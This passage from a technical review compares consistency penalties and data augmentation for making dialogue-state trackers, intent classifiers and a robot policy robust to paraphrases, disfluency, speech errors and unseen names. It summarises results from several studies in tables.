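Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, report stronger results for a penalty. They trained language models to write out the intent and slots of single requests, then altered the requests with synonyms, paraphrases or words that sound alike. Their loss has three weighted parts:

total loss = λ₁ × loss on the original + λ₂ × loss on the altered version + λ₃ × JS divergence

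The JS (Jensen–Shannon) divergence compares each output distribution with the average of the two. If m = ½(p + q), then:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it doesn't matter which one comes first.

On average, this training recovered 59% of the intent accuracy and 69% of the slot performance lost to the alterations. If intent accuracy had fallen from 90% to 80%, for example, the training would bring it back to 85.9%. The method also beat data augmentation while using a tenth as many altered examples, so having more examples can't explain its advantage. These averages combine paraphrases with changes to individual words, so they don't show how much the penalty helped with paraphrases alone.

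The penalty is also cruder for paraphrases. When only single words change, it can compare the model's outputs position by position. A paraphrase may have a different length, so Qiang and colleagues average the probabilities over the whole output before comparing them. If a model swapped the labels for departure and destination, the average could stay the same, and only the loss on the paraphrase would correct the error.

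In a robot experiment, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from a similar penalty. Their paper, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tested OpenVLA, a language model adapted to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The released model had learned ten simulated tasks, each with one fixed instruction. They trained it further on 210 paraphrases of those instructions, with and without a penalty on the KL divergence between its movements for the original and reworded instructions.

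| Further training | Original instructions, tasks completed (%) | Paraphrases, tasks completed (%) | Paraphrases kept out of training, tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Original instructions only | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| Paraphrases only | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Originals and paraphrases equally, with penalty | 84.4 | 81.6 | 81.2 |

Training on paraphrases removed almost all of the drop in success, but more training on the original instructions did not. Adding the penalty lowered success on the withheld paraphrases by 2.4 points compared with training on paraphrases alone, with a 95% interval from a loss of 8.0 points to a gain of 3.2. On the familiar paraphrases, the model trained with the penalty completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 78.4% for a version trained on half paraphrases without it, so a small benefit is possible.

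Li and colleagues attribute the result to training on paraphrases, which already brings the model's responses closer together. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, no penalty improved on augmentation when the altered training images covered every angle in the test. When the altered images covered only a narrow range of angles, DAIR did better with a tenth of the images altered than augmentation did with all of them altered. Penalties may therefore be most useful when altered examples are scarce or differ from the inputs the model receives in use, which would also fit Qiang and colleagues' results.

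### Training a model to check its own answer

A model can also learn consistency without a penalty term. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) trained three small language models to restate a multiple-choice question, write a paraphrase of it and check that the same answer still applied. The questions came from public test sets, and each appeared in its original wording and in two machine-made paraphrases.

For each question, Choi measured how much accuracy varied across the three wordings, then combined the results into a score:

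consistency = −log₂(average standard deviation of accuracy)

A score of 2 means an average standard deviation of 0.25, or 25 points, and each increase of 1 in the score halves the deviation. The table converts the published scores back into standard deviations.

| Model and questions | Accuracy before training (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Standard deviation before (points) | Standard deviation after (points) |
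|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1 | 79.8 | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 73.8 | 68.5 | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7 | 73.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 34.4 | 40.5 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2 | 82.1 | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 94.2 | 95.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Training usually improved both accuracy and consistency. On maths, though, Llama became more consistent while its accuracy fell by 5.3 points. A model can also be consistently wrong. Before training, Mistral was more consistent on maths than Llama, even though it got only about a third of the answers right.

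The study may overstate the effect of the training, for two reasons. The trained models received a different test prompt, which told them to paraphrase the question first, so the prompt could explain some of the improvement. Choi also selected questions on which Llama-3.1-8B had been inconsistent, so some of that model's improvement could come from the selection, as in Einolghozati and colleagues' test.

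### Agreeing by ignoring the request

The easiest way to satisfy a consistency penalty is to give the same answer whatever the user says. Suppose a model chooses among 11 intents and gives each a probability of 1/11 for every request. Its loss is always ln 11, or about 2.40, so its DAIR penalty is zero. The best possible model under DAIR can't have a higher average total than this one, which means that:

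λ × average penalty ≤ 2.40

With λ = 10, the model's average penalty is at most 0.24. A larger λ therefore guarantees more consistency, but not that the answers are right.

Scores that measure only agreement have the same weakness. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), which trains language models without labels to cope with changes in their prompts, describes two such scores from earlier work, the share of answer pairs that agree and the share of answers that fall in the largest group of matching answers. If a model answers five paraphrases with A, A, A, B and B, four of the ten pairs agree and three of the five answers are A, so it scores 40% on the first and 60% on the second. It would score 100% on both if it gave the same wrong answer five times.

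Huang and colleagues measured the trade-off in a system that answers questions about pictures. They removed an object irrelevant to the question, so the answer should have stayed the same. As they raised λ from 0.72 to 10, the share of answers that changed fell from 6.67% to 3.91%, but accuracy on the original pictures fell from 64.89% to 57.70%.

They also removed objects that did matter, such as one of two zebras when the question was how many there were. Output matching and augmentation alone had almost the same accuracy on this test (48.20% and 48.32%), which hid how much worse output matching was at adapting to the change. Only 34.8% of the output-matching model's right answers stayed right when the picture and the correct answer changed, compared with 56.3% for augmentation alone and 71.6% for DAIR.

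Li and colleagues measured directly whether robots were following their instructions. They gave a robot the instruction for a different task but still checked whether it completed the original one. If it did, it hadn't needed the instruction. They calculated:

reliance on the instruction = (success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) ÷ success with the right instruction

OpenVLA-OFT is a stronger version of OpenVLA, and Object, Spatial and Goal are different sets of tasks.

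| Model and tasks | Right instruction, tasks completed (%) | Wrong instruction, original task completed (%) | Reliance (%) | Effect of paraphrasing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 98.0 | 96.4 | 2 | −1.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial | 96.8 | 74.4 | 23 | −1.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100 | −10.4 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 85.6 | 2.4 | 97 | −38.0 |

OpenVLA-OFT looks robust to paraphrasing on the Object tasks because the scene is usually enough to identify the task. On the Goal tasks, where only the instruction identifies the task, paraphrasing lowered its success rate by 10.4 points.

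Training OpenVLA on paraphrases left its reliance on the instruction at 97%, so it hadn't become robust by ignoring it. With the consistency penalty, reliance was 94%. A drop would be a concern if the penalty caused it, but this difference is too small to show that it did.

A similar test could give a tracker a paraphrase and a counterfactual version of each request, and count a success only if the tracker kept its answer for the paraphrase and changed it correctly for the counterfactual. Huang and colleagues' MultiWOZ test covers part of this, because a tracker that ignored the new names would fail. Output matching's 12.6-point drop on that test is what one would expect if the penalty had made the tracker less sensitive to names, although the published scores don't show which wrong names it output.

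## Does training on rewritten conversations work better than regularisation?

Training on rewritten conversations usually works better than regularisation, provided the added conversations resemble those the model will later handle. Retraining on counterfactual conversations recovered about 80% of the accuracy TripPy had lost on CoCo's hardest test, a larger share than dropout or input noise recovered in the MultiWOZ experiments described earlier. The gains are smaller when people write or speak the test requests themselves, and smaller for paraphrases than for most other alterations.

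### Retraining on counterfactual conversations

Li and colleagues used CoCo+ to generate training conversations with rare slot combinations, added them to the MultiWOZ training data and retrained their three trackers. TripPy's joint goal accuracy rose from 35.5% to 56.2% on the hardest counterfactual test and from 61.3% to 62.6% on the ordinary test, narrowing the gap between the two from 25.8 points to 6.4. TripPy's standard training already includes 30% dropout, so the new conversations improved robustness beyond what dropout had achieved.

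The team drew the training values and the test values from separate lists, so TripPy couldn't have improved by memorising the test's hotel names. But the same language model wrote both sets of conversations, using the same dictionary of rare combinations and the same filters. TripPy may have learned that language model's style and even some of its mistakes, such as recording parking for a user who declined it. The "rare" combinations were also no longer rare in TripPy's training data. The experiment shows that TripPy can learn to handle CoCo's requests, but not that it would improve as much on requests written by people.

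Adding more generated examples also helped on the ordinary test. These scores use TripPy's own clean-up script, which gives lower figures than the one used above:

| Generated examples, relative to the original training data | TripPy, ordinary test (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.04 |
| Equal amount | 56.00 |
| 2 times | 56.94 |
| 4 times | 59.73 |
| 8 times | 60.53 |

Going from four times to eight times added only 0.8 points. Li and colleagues didn't report how the larger amounts affected the counterfactual tests.

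### Training on one generator and testing on another

Lai and colleagues provide a partial check on the shared generator. They trained the same trackers on conversations from CUDA, their own, more varied generator, and compared the results with those from value substitution and from CoCo's data. All figures are joint goal accuracy.

| Data added | TripPy, ordinary (%) | TripPy, CoCo+ rare (%) | SimpleTOD, ordinary (%) | SimpleTOD, CoCo+ rare (%) | TRADE, ordinary (%) | TRADE, CoCo+ rare (%) |
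|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.72 | 28.38 | 49.19 | 19.20 | 44.08 | 16.65 |
| Value substitution | 59.48 | 39.42 | 50.50 | 26.26 | 43.76 | 16.42 |
| CUDA | 61.28 | 48.83 | 50.14 | 29.32 | 44.86 | 17.79 |
| CoCo | 60.46 | 56.50 | 50.25 | 30.60 | 43.53 | 18.01 |

On the counterfactual test, which was generated with CoCo, TripPy gained 20.5 points from training on CUDA's data and 28.1 from training on CoCo's. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement therefore remained when the training data came from a different generator. The other 7.7 points are a rough estimate of the advantage of training on data from the test's own generator. Lai and colleagues call the comparison unfair because of this advantage.

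Even the CUDA result may be too favourable. Lai and colleagues took their values from CoCo's out-of-domain dictionary, which appears to have supplied the test values too, so the tracker may have already seen those names in training. CUDA is also a version of T5 trained, like CoCo's generator, on MultiWOZ conversations, so both imitate the same crowd workers.

Augmentation hardly helped TRADE, raising its score on the counterfactual test by at most 1.4 points, although Li and colleagues had found that retraining helped all three trackers. TRADE is the only one of the three without a pretrained language model, which may limit what it can learn from the added sentences, but neither team tested that explanation.

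### Which alterations does LAUG's training help with?

Liu and colleagues also used their LAUG toolkit for training. They altered as many utterances as the original training set contained, divided equally among the toolkit's four alterations. They then trained each model further on the original and altered utterances together. To see what each alteration contributed, they repeated the training with one of them left out. Here are BERT's F1 scores on MultiWOZ:

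| Training data | Original test | Word changes | Paraphrases | Speech recognition | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 93.40 | 90.96 | 88.51 | 82.35 | 85.98 |
| All four alterations added | 93.32 | 92.23 | 89.45 | 89.86 | 92.71 |
| All except word changes | 93.23 | 90.94 | 89.42 | 89.93 | 92.82 |
| All except paraphrases | 93.08 | 92.24 | 88.62 | 89.80 | 92.62 |
| All except speech recognition | 93.43 | 92.30 | 89.50 | 83.48 | 93.07 |
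| All except disfluency | 93.11 | 92.15 | 89.44 | 90.00 | 85.22 |

Training BERT on one type of alteration mainly made it more robust to that same type. When its training included the other three alterations but no disfluent examples, its score on disfluent speech fell to 85.22, slightly below that of the model trained without augmentation.

Training with all four alterations recovered 91% of the F1 that BERT had lost to disfluency and 68% of its loss to speech recognition errors, but only 19% of its loss to paraphrasing. The other four models gained between 0.8 and 2.1 points on paraphrases. The gains on paraphrases are weak given that SC-GPT wrote both the training and the test paraphrases, so the models could have learned its style.

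Disfluency may be easier to learn because it follows a few patterns. Most of BERT's loss came from self-corrections such as "Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge". Removing these from the test raised the score of the model without augmentation from 85.98 to 91.05. A model can learn to prefer the value after "sorry I mean", but no such rule covers paraphrases.

More data of the same kind would probably not have helped BERT, whose scores on the altered tests stopped improving once the altered utterances numbered about half the originals. GPT-2's scores kept rising up to four times the original amount, the most the team tried.

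### When people choose the words

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on 240 spoken requests. They sampled 120 combinations of dialogue acts from the MultiWOZ test set and asked people to express each in two ways, in their own words. The speakers recorded themselves on their own computers, with whatever background noise there was. A speech recogniser turned the recordings into text, and people checked the labels.

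| Model | Spoken requests, original training (F1) | Spoken requests, augmented training (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| MILU | 63.55 | 66.77 |
| BERT | 65.22 | 69.12 |

The test on spoken requests matters more than the synthetic tests because LAUG did not produce its requests, so a model can't do well just by recognising patterns the toolkit introduces. Augmentation recovered 64% of BERT's average loss across the four synthetic alterations. Without augmentation, BERT scored 28.2 points lower on the spoken requests than on the original test, and augmentation recovered 3.9 of those points, or 14%. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a spoken request can combine unusual wording, recognition errors and noise, but the difference is large.

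The improvement also seems to have come from speech and noise more than from wording. The team sorted BERT's errors by cause, allowing an error to have more than one:

| Cause | Errors, original training | Errors, augmented training |
|---|---|---|
| Language variety | 21 | 20 |
| Speech characteristics | 14 | 11 |
| Noise | 12 | 10 |
| Other | 14 | 14 |

Language variety was the most common cause both times. In one example, a speaker asked "How much should I pay for the train ticket?" BERT did not detect a request with either kind of training, but augmentation corrected MILU's answer.

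These counts are too small to support firm conclusions. The published percentages imply that BERT's wrong outputs fell from 48 to 44. Even if augmentation fixed four requests and broke none, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. If it fixed seven and broke three, the probability would be about one in three. The error counts also may not cover the whole test, because an F1 of 65 seems low for a model with only 48 wrong outputs on 240 requests.

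A second experiment avoids speech recognition. Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, had trained annotators rewrite requests by hand, leaving the slot values alone. They compared a BERT model with and without machine-made alterations in its training data, using ATIS (air travel queries) and Snips (voice assistant commands). The table gives intent accuracy on ATIS:

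| Alteration | Unaltered requests (%) | Rewritten by people, ordinary training (%) | Rewritten by people, augmented training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 97.1 | 90.9 | 90.5 |
| Synonyms | 96.9 | 57.6 | 90.4 |
| Abbreviations | 96.0 | 86.5 | 88.9 |

The paraphrase result agrees with what Liu and colleagues found. Training on paraphrases made by back-translation through Chinese recovered none of the loss on 217 human paraphrases. The 0.4-point fall is about one request. On Snips, paraphrasing had barely lowered the model's performance, so augmentation had little to recover.

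The synonym result shows that machine-made examples can protect a model against changes made by people. The original model had linked single words to intents, so replacing "flights" with "planes" could make it answer a question about flights as if it were about aircraft. Training on synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary of related words, broke that link.

The training data's coverage probably explains much of the difference between alterations. The data contained only 40% of the abbreviations that the annotators used for ATIS, and the model stayed well below its usual accuracy. For Snips, it contained 74%, and the model returned to its usual accuracy. A list can cover most common synonyms or abbreviations, but not all the ways a person might rephrase a whole sentence.

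### Random strings in place of names

Augmentation is better suited to unfamiliar names, because the added names need not be the ones users later mention. In *Data Augmentation for Copy-Mechanism in Dialogue State Tracking*, Song, Zang and Hu (2021) used 50% dropout to train a small tracker that copies values from the conversation. It scored well on familiar values and very badly on new ones.

Their remedy removes every real value from the training data:

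1. Replace each value with a placeholder.
2. Draw a sample of training examples and fill each placeholder with a different random string of letters and spaces.
3. Train on the sample for ten epochs.
4. Test the tracker on a development set of unfamiliar values.
5. Draw a new sample and repeat, stopping after five rounds without improvement.

A request for Thai food might therefore become a request for "qeb rtuvka" food. As with slot value dropout, the tracker has to find the value from the surrounding words. The table gives F1 for slots with open-ended values, such as food and place names:

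| Dataset | New values in the test | Original test, before | Original test, after | New values, before | New values, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOZ 2.0 | real foods | 92.41 | 91.95 | 8.20 | 88.19 |
| DSTC2 | real foods | 98.50 | 96.05 | 3.28 | 94.60 |
| MultiWOZ 2.0 | random strings | 92.97 | 90.32 | 36.07 | 88.47 |

The first two rows are more convincing than the MultiWOZ row, because the tracker trained on random strings and then found real food names it had never seen. In the MultiWOZ row, the test values are also random strings, so the training data resembled the test data. Song and colleagues also used unfamiliar values to decide when to stop training, which would have helped the augmented tracker, but this is unlikely to explain gains of 80 points or more.

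Variety seems to matter more than realism. Song and colleagues made ten copies of the WOZ 2.0 training data and varied the number of different food names from 70 to 3,000. Accuracy on new foods rose quickly and then levelled off, and random strings worked about as well as names collected from Wikipedia. Using the names equally often helped when there were few of them, but made little difference once there were enough.

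TripPy-R's token noising uses a similar idea but produced a much smaller gain. The two trackers and their tests differ too much to show whether Song and colleagues' method did better because it replaces every value. Their scores are for single slots, so an F1 of 88 doesn't mean that 88% of belief states would be right. Like token noising, their method doesn't train the tracker on paraphrases.

### Learning related skills first

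Cho and colleagues trained their tracker, PrefineDST, without altered conversations. They first trained it on related skills, using about 771,000 examples from eight datasets. Most of these datasets are unrelated to booking, but one is the Schema-Guided dataset.

The last three columns of the table give consistent joint goal accuracy as a share of all turns. SOLOIST is another BART tracker, trained on the Schema-Guided conversations but not the other seven datasets.

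| Tracker | Original test, joint goal accuracy (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Disfluency (%) | Unseen names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-DST | 52.5 | 43.0 | 36.5 | 9.8 |
| SOLOIST | 54.8 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 10.7 |
| PrefineDST | 55.7 | 46.1 | 41.8 | 11.0 |
| TripPy | 62.3 | 36.2 | 27.7 | 16.5 |

(BART-DST scored 61.1% in an earlier version of this work. The later version also scores the generating trackers on "don't care" slots, which probably explains the lower figure.)

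PrefineDST beat BART-DST in every column, but it was also more accurate on the original requests. Dividing consistent accuracy by original accuracy shows that about 82% of BART-DST's right answers stayed right after paraphrasing, compared with 83% of PrefineDST's. The extra training made the tracker better overall but not noticeably less sensitive to wording, except for disfluency, where the share rose from about 70% to 75%. SOLOIST achieved most of the improvement on the original test with one extra dataset, so much of PrefineDST's gain there may come from the additional conversations.

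PrefineDST still handled unseen names poorly, even though it was trained on four datasets that give practice at copying. It got only 11.0% of turns right with both the original and the scrambled names. When it filled a name slot in the scrambled test, the name appeared in the conversation 76.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for BART-DST and 81.1% for SOLOIST. Training on random strings, by contrast, gives a tracker direct practice at copying names it doesn't know.

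### Paraphrases or new requests from a language model?

Developers can now ask a language model to write the extra examples. Vlachos, Stafylakis and Androutsopoulos (2024) compared this with seven other methods in *Comparing Data Augmentation Methods for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog Systems*. They trained UBAR, the predecessor of UBARv2, on 850 MultiWOZ conversations (about 10% of the training set) and one altered copy of each. The table gives the same combined score that UBARv2's developers used.

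| Altered copies | Combined score |
|---|---|
| None | 75.88 |
| Words swapped for others with similar word vectors | 84.69 |
| Parts of the sentence reordered | 84.59 |
| Paraphrases by PEGASUS, a dedicated model | 83.16 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-3.5 | 81.48 |
| Back-translation through French | 81.31 |
| System replies taken from similar turns | 80.78 |
| Words swapped for RoBERTa's predictions | 80.11 |
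| New conversations assembled from existing turns | 79.94 |

Every method raised the score, but GPT-3.5's fluent paraphrases raised it less than swapping words or shuffling parts of sentences did. The team used the ordinary MultiWOZ test, so the scores measure how well each method compensated for scarce data, not how well the system handled unfamiliar wording. The benefit shrank when the team started with 25% of the training set. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and the team gave it only a simple instruction.

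Paraphrases may add too little new material to the training data. Axman, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Data Augmentation for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems*, hid one user turn in a conversation and had a BART model write a replacement from the turns before and after it. The replacement had to fit the conversation but didn't have to mean the same as the original. A system based on SOLOIST successfully completed 73.3% of test conversations when trained without augmentation, 72.2% with paraphrases added and 81.6% with the new turns added.

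An 8-point gain is surprisingly large, since the team added altered copies of only 5% of the conversations. Other versions of their method scored from 72.8% to 79.4%, and they report no repeated runs, so chance may account for some of the gain. On the larger Schema-Guided dataset, the best version raised a tracker's joint goal accuracy by only 1.6 points, from 24.1% to 25.7%. Neither study tested the systems on altered requests.

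Li, Tan and colleagues' robot experiment is the clearest recent evidence that training on paraphrases helps. But their robot only had to tell ten tasks apart, while a tracker must also recover names, times and numbers.

### Direct comparisons with a regulariser

Among the teams that tested both augmentation with altered examples and a consistency penalty, Einolghozati et al. and Huang et al. gained more from augmentation, while Qiang et al. gained more from the penalty. All of these penalties also needed altered examples, so none of the experiments shows that a regulariser can replace augmentation.

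Krone and colleagues tried adding noise at an earlier stage. They continued BERT's general pretraining on Wikipedia and books, with 5% of the words misspelled, in the hope that one round of noisy training would serve every later task. The table gives slot F1 on misspelled requests:

| Where the misspellings were added | ATIS | Snips |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| General pretraining | 86.8 | 91.9 |
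| Training for the task | 94.3 | 95.3 |
| Both | 94.5 | 95.1 |

Adding noise to the task's training data recovered most of the lost performance, but adding it to the general pretraining text had almost no effect. The noisy pretraining lasted only 9,500 steps, so a longer run might have done better.

None of these experiments compares augmentation with dropout alone, so the closest evidence is indirect. TripPy and the tracker by Song and colleagues both failed on new values despite dropout, then improved greatly after training on new data.

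### What augmentation costs

Dropout takes one line of code and needs no new labels. Augmentation takes more computing, though the amount varies widely. Adding eight generated examples for each original makes the training set nine times as large. PrefineDST's preliminary training took about 400 A100 GPU-hours, and adapting it to MultiWOZ took another 170, including repeated runs to choose settings. Axman and colleagues trained their generator in about three hours on one older GPU. If altered examples already exist, DAIR's penalty adds little computing, but it requires a record of which original each one came from.

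Keeping the labels correct is often the harder part of rewriting a conversation, because every later mention of a changed value has to change as well. *A Fast and Robust BERT-based Dialogue State Tracker for Schema-Guided Dialogue Dataset* (2020) describes updating whole conversations in this way. The method excluded slots whose values had no marked position in the text and conversations that covered several services. The number of training steps stayed the same when ten times as much data was added, so longer training couldn't explain any gain.

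Free rewriting makes labelling even harder. In one of Axman and colleagues' examples, the user asks for an expensive Indian restaurant, but the generated turn mentions only Indian food. The method keeps the original labels, so the tracker would learn to record a price range that the generated turn doesn't mention.

Automatic filters can discard useful examples along with bad ones. When Vlachos and colleagues swapped words, they kept a new sentence only if a model trained on the original data gave the same answer as before. This removes sentences whose meaning has changed, but also harmless rewordings that the model gets wrong, which are the most useful examples for training a robust model.

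Developers must also guess which alterations users will make, and a wrong guess can make the model worse. Huang and colleagues trained a model to tell handwritten 6s from 9s, adding upside-down copies with the labels swapped, and then tested it on digits tilted by up to 60 degrees. It was generally less accurate than a model trained on the original digits alone. When they also used the DAIR penalty, the model was more accurate than the one trained on the originals at the larger angles, even though its training data contained no tilted digits.
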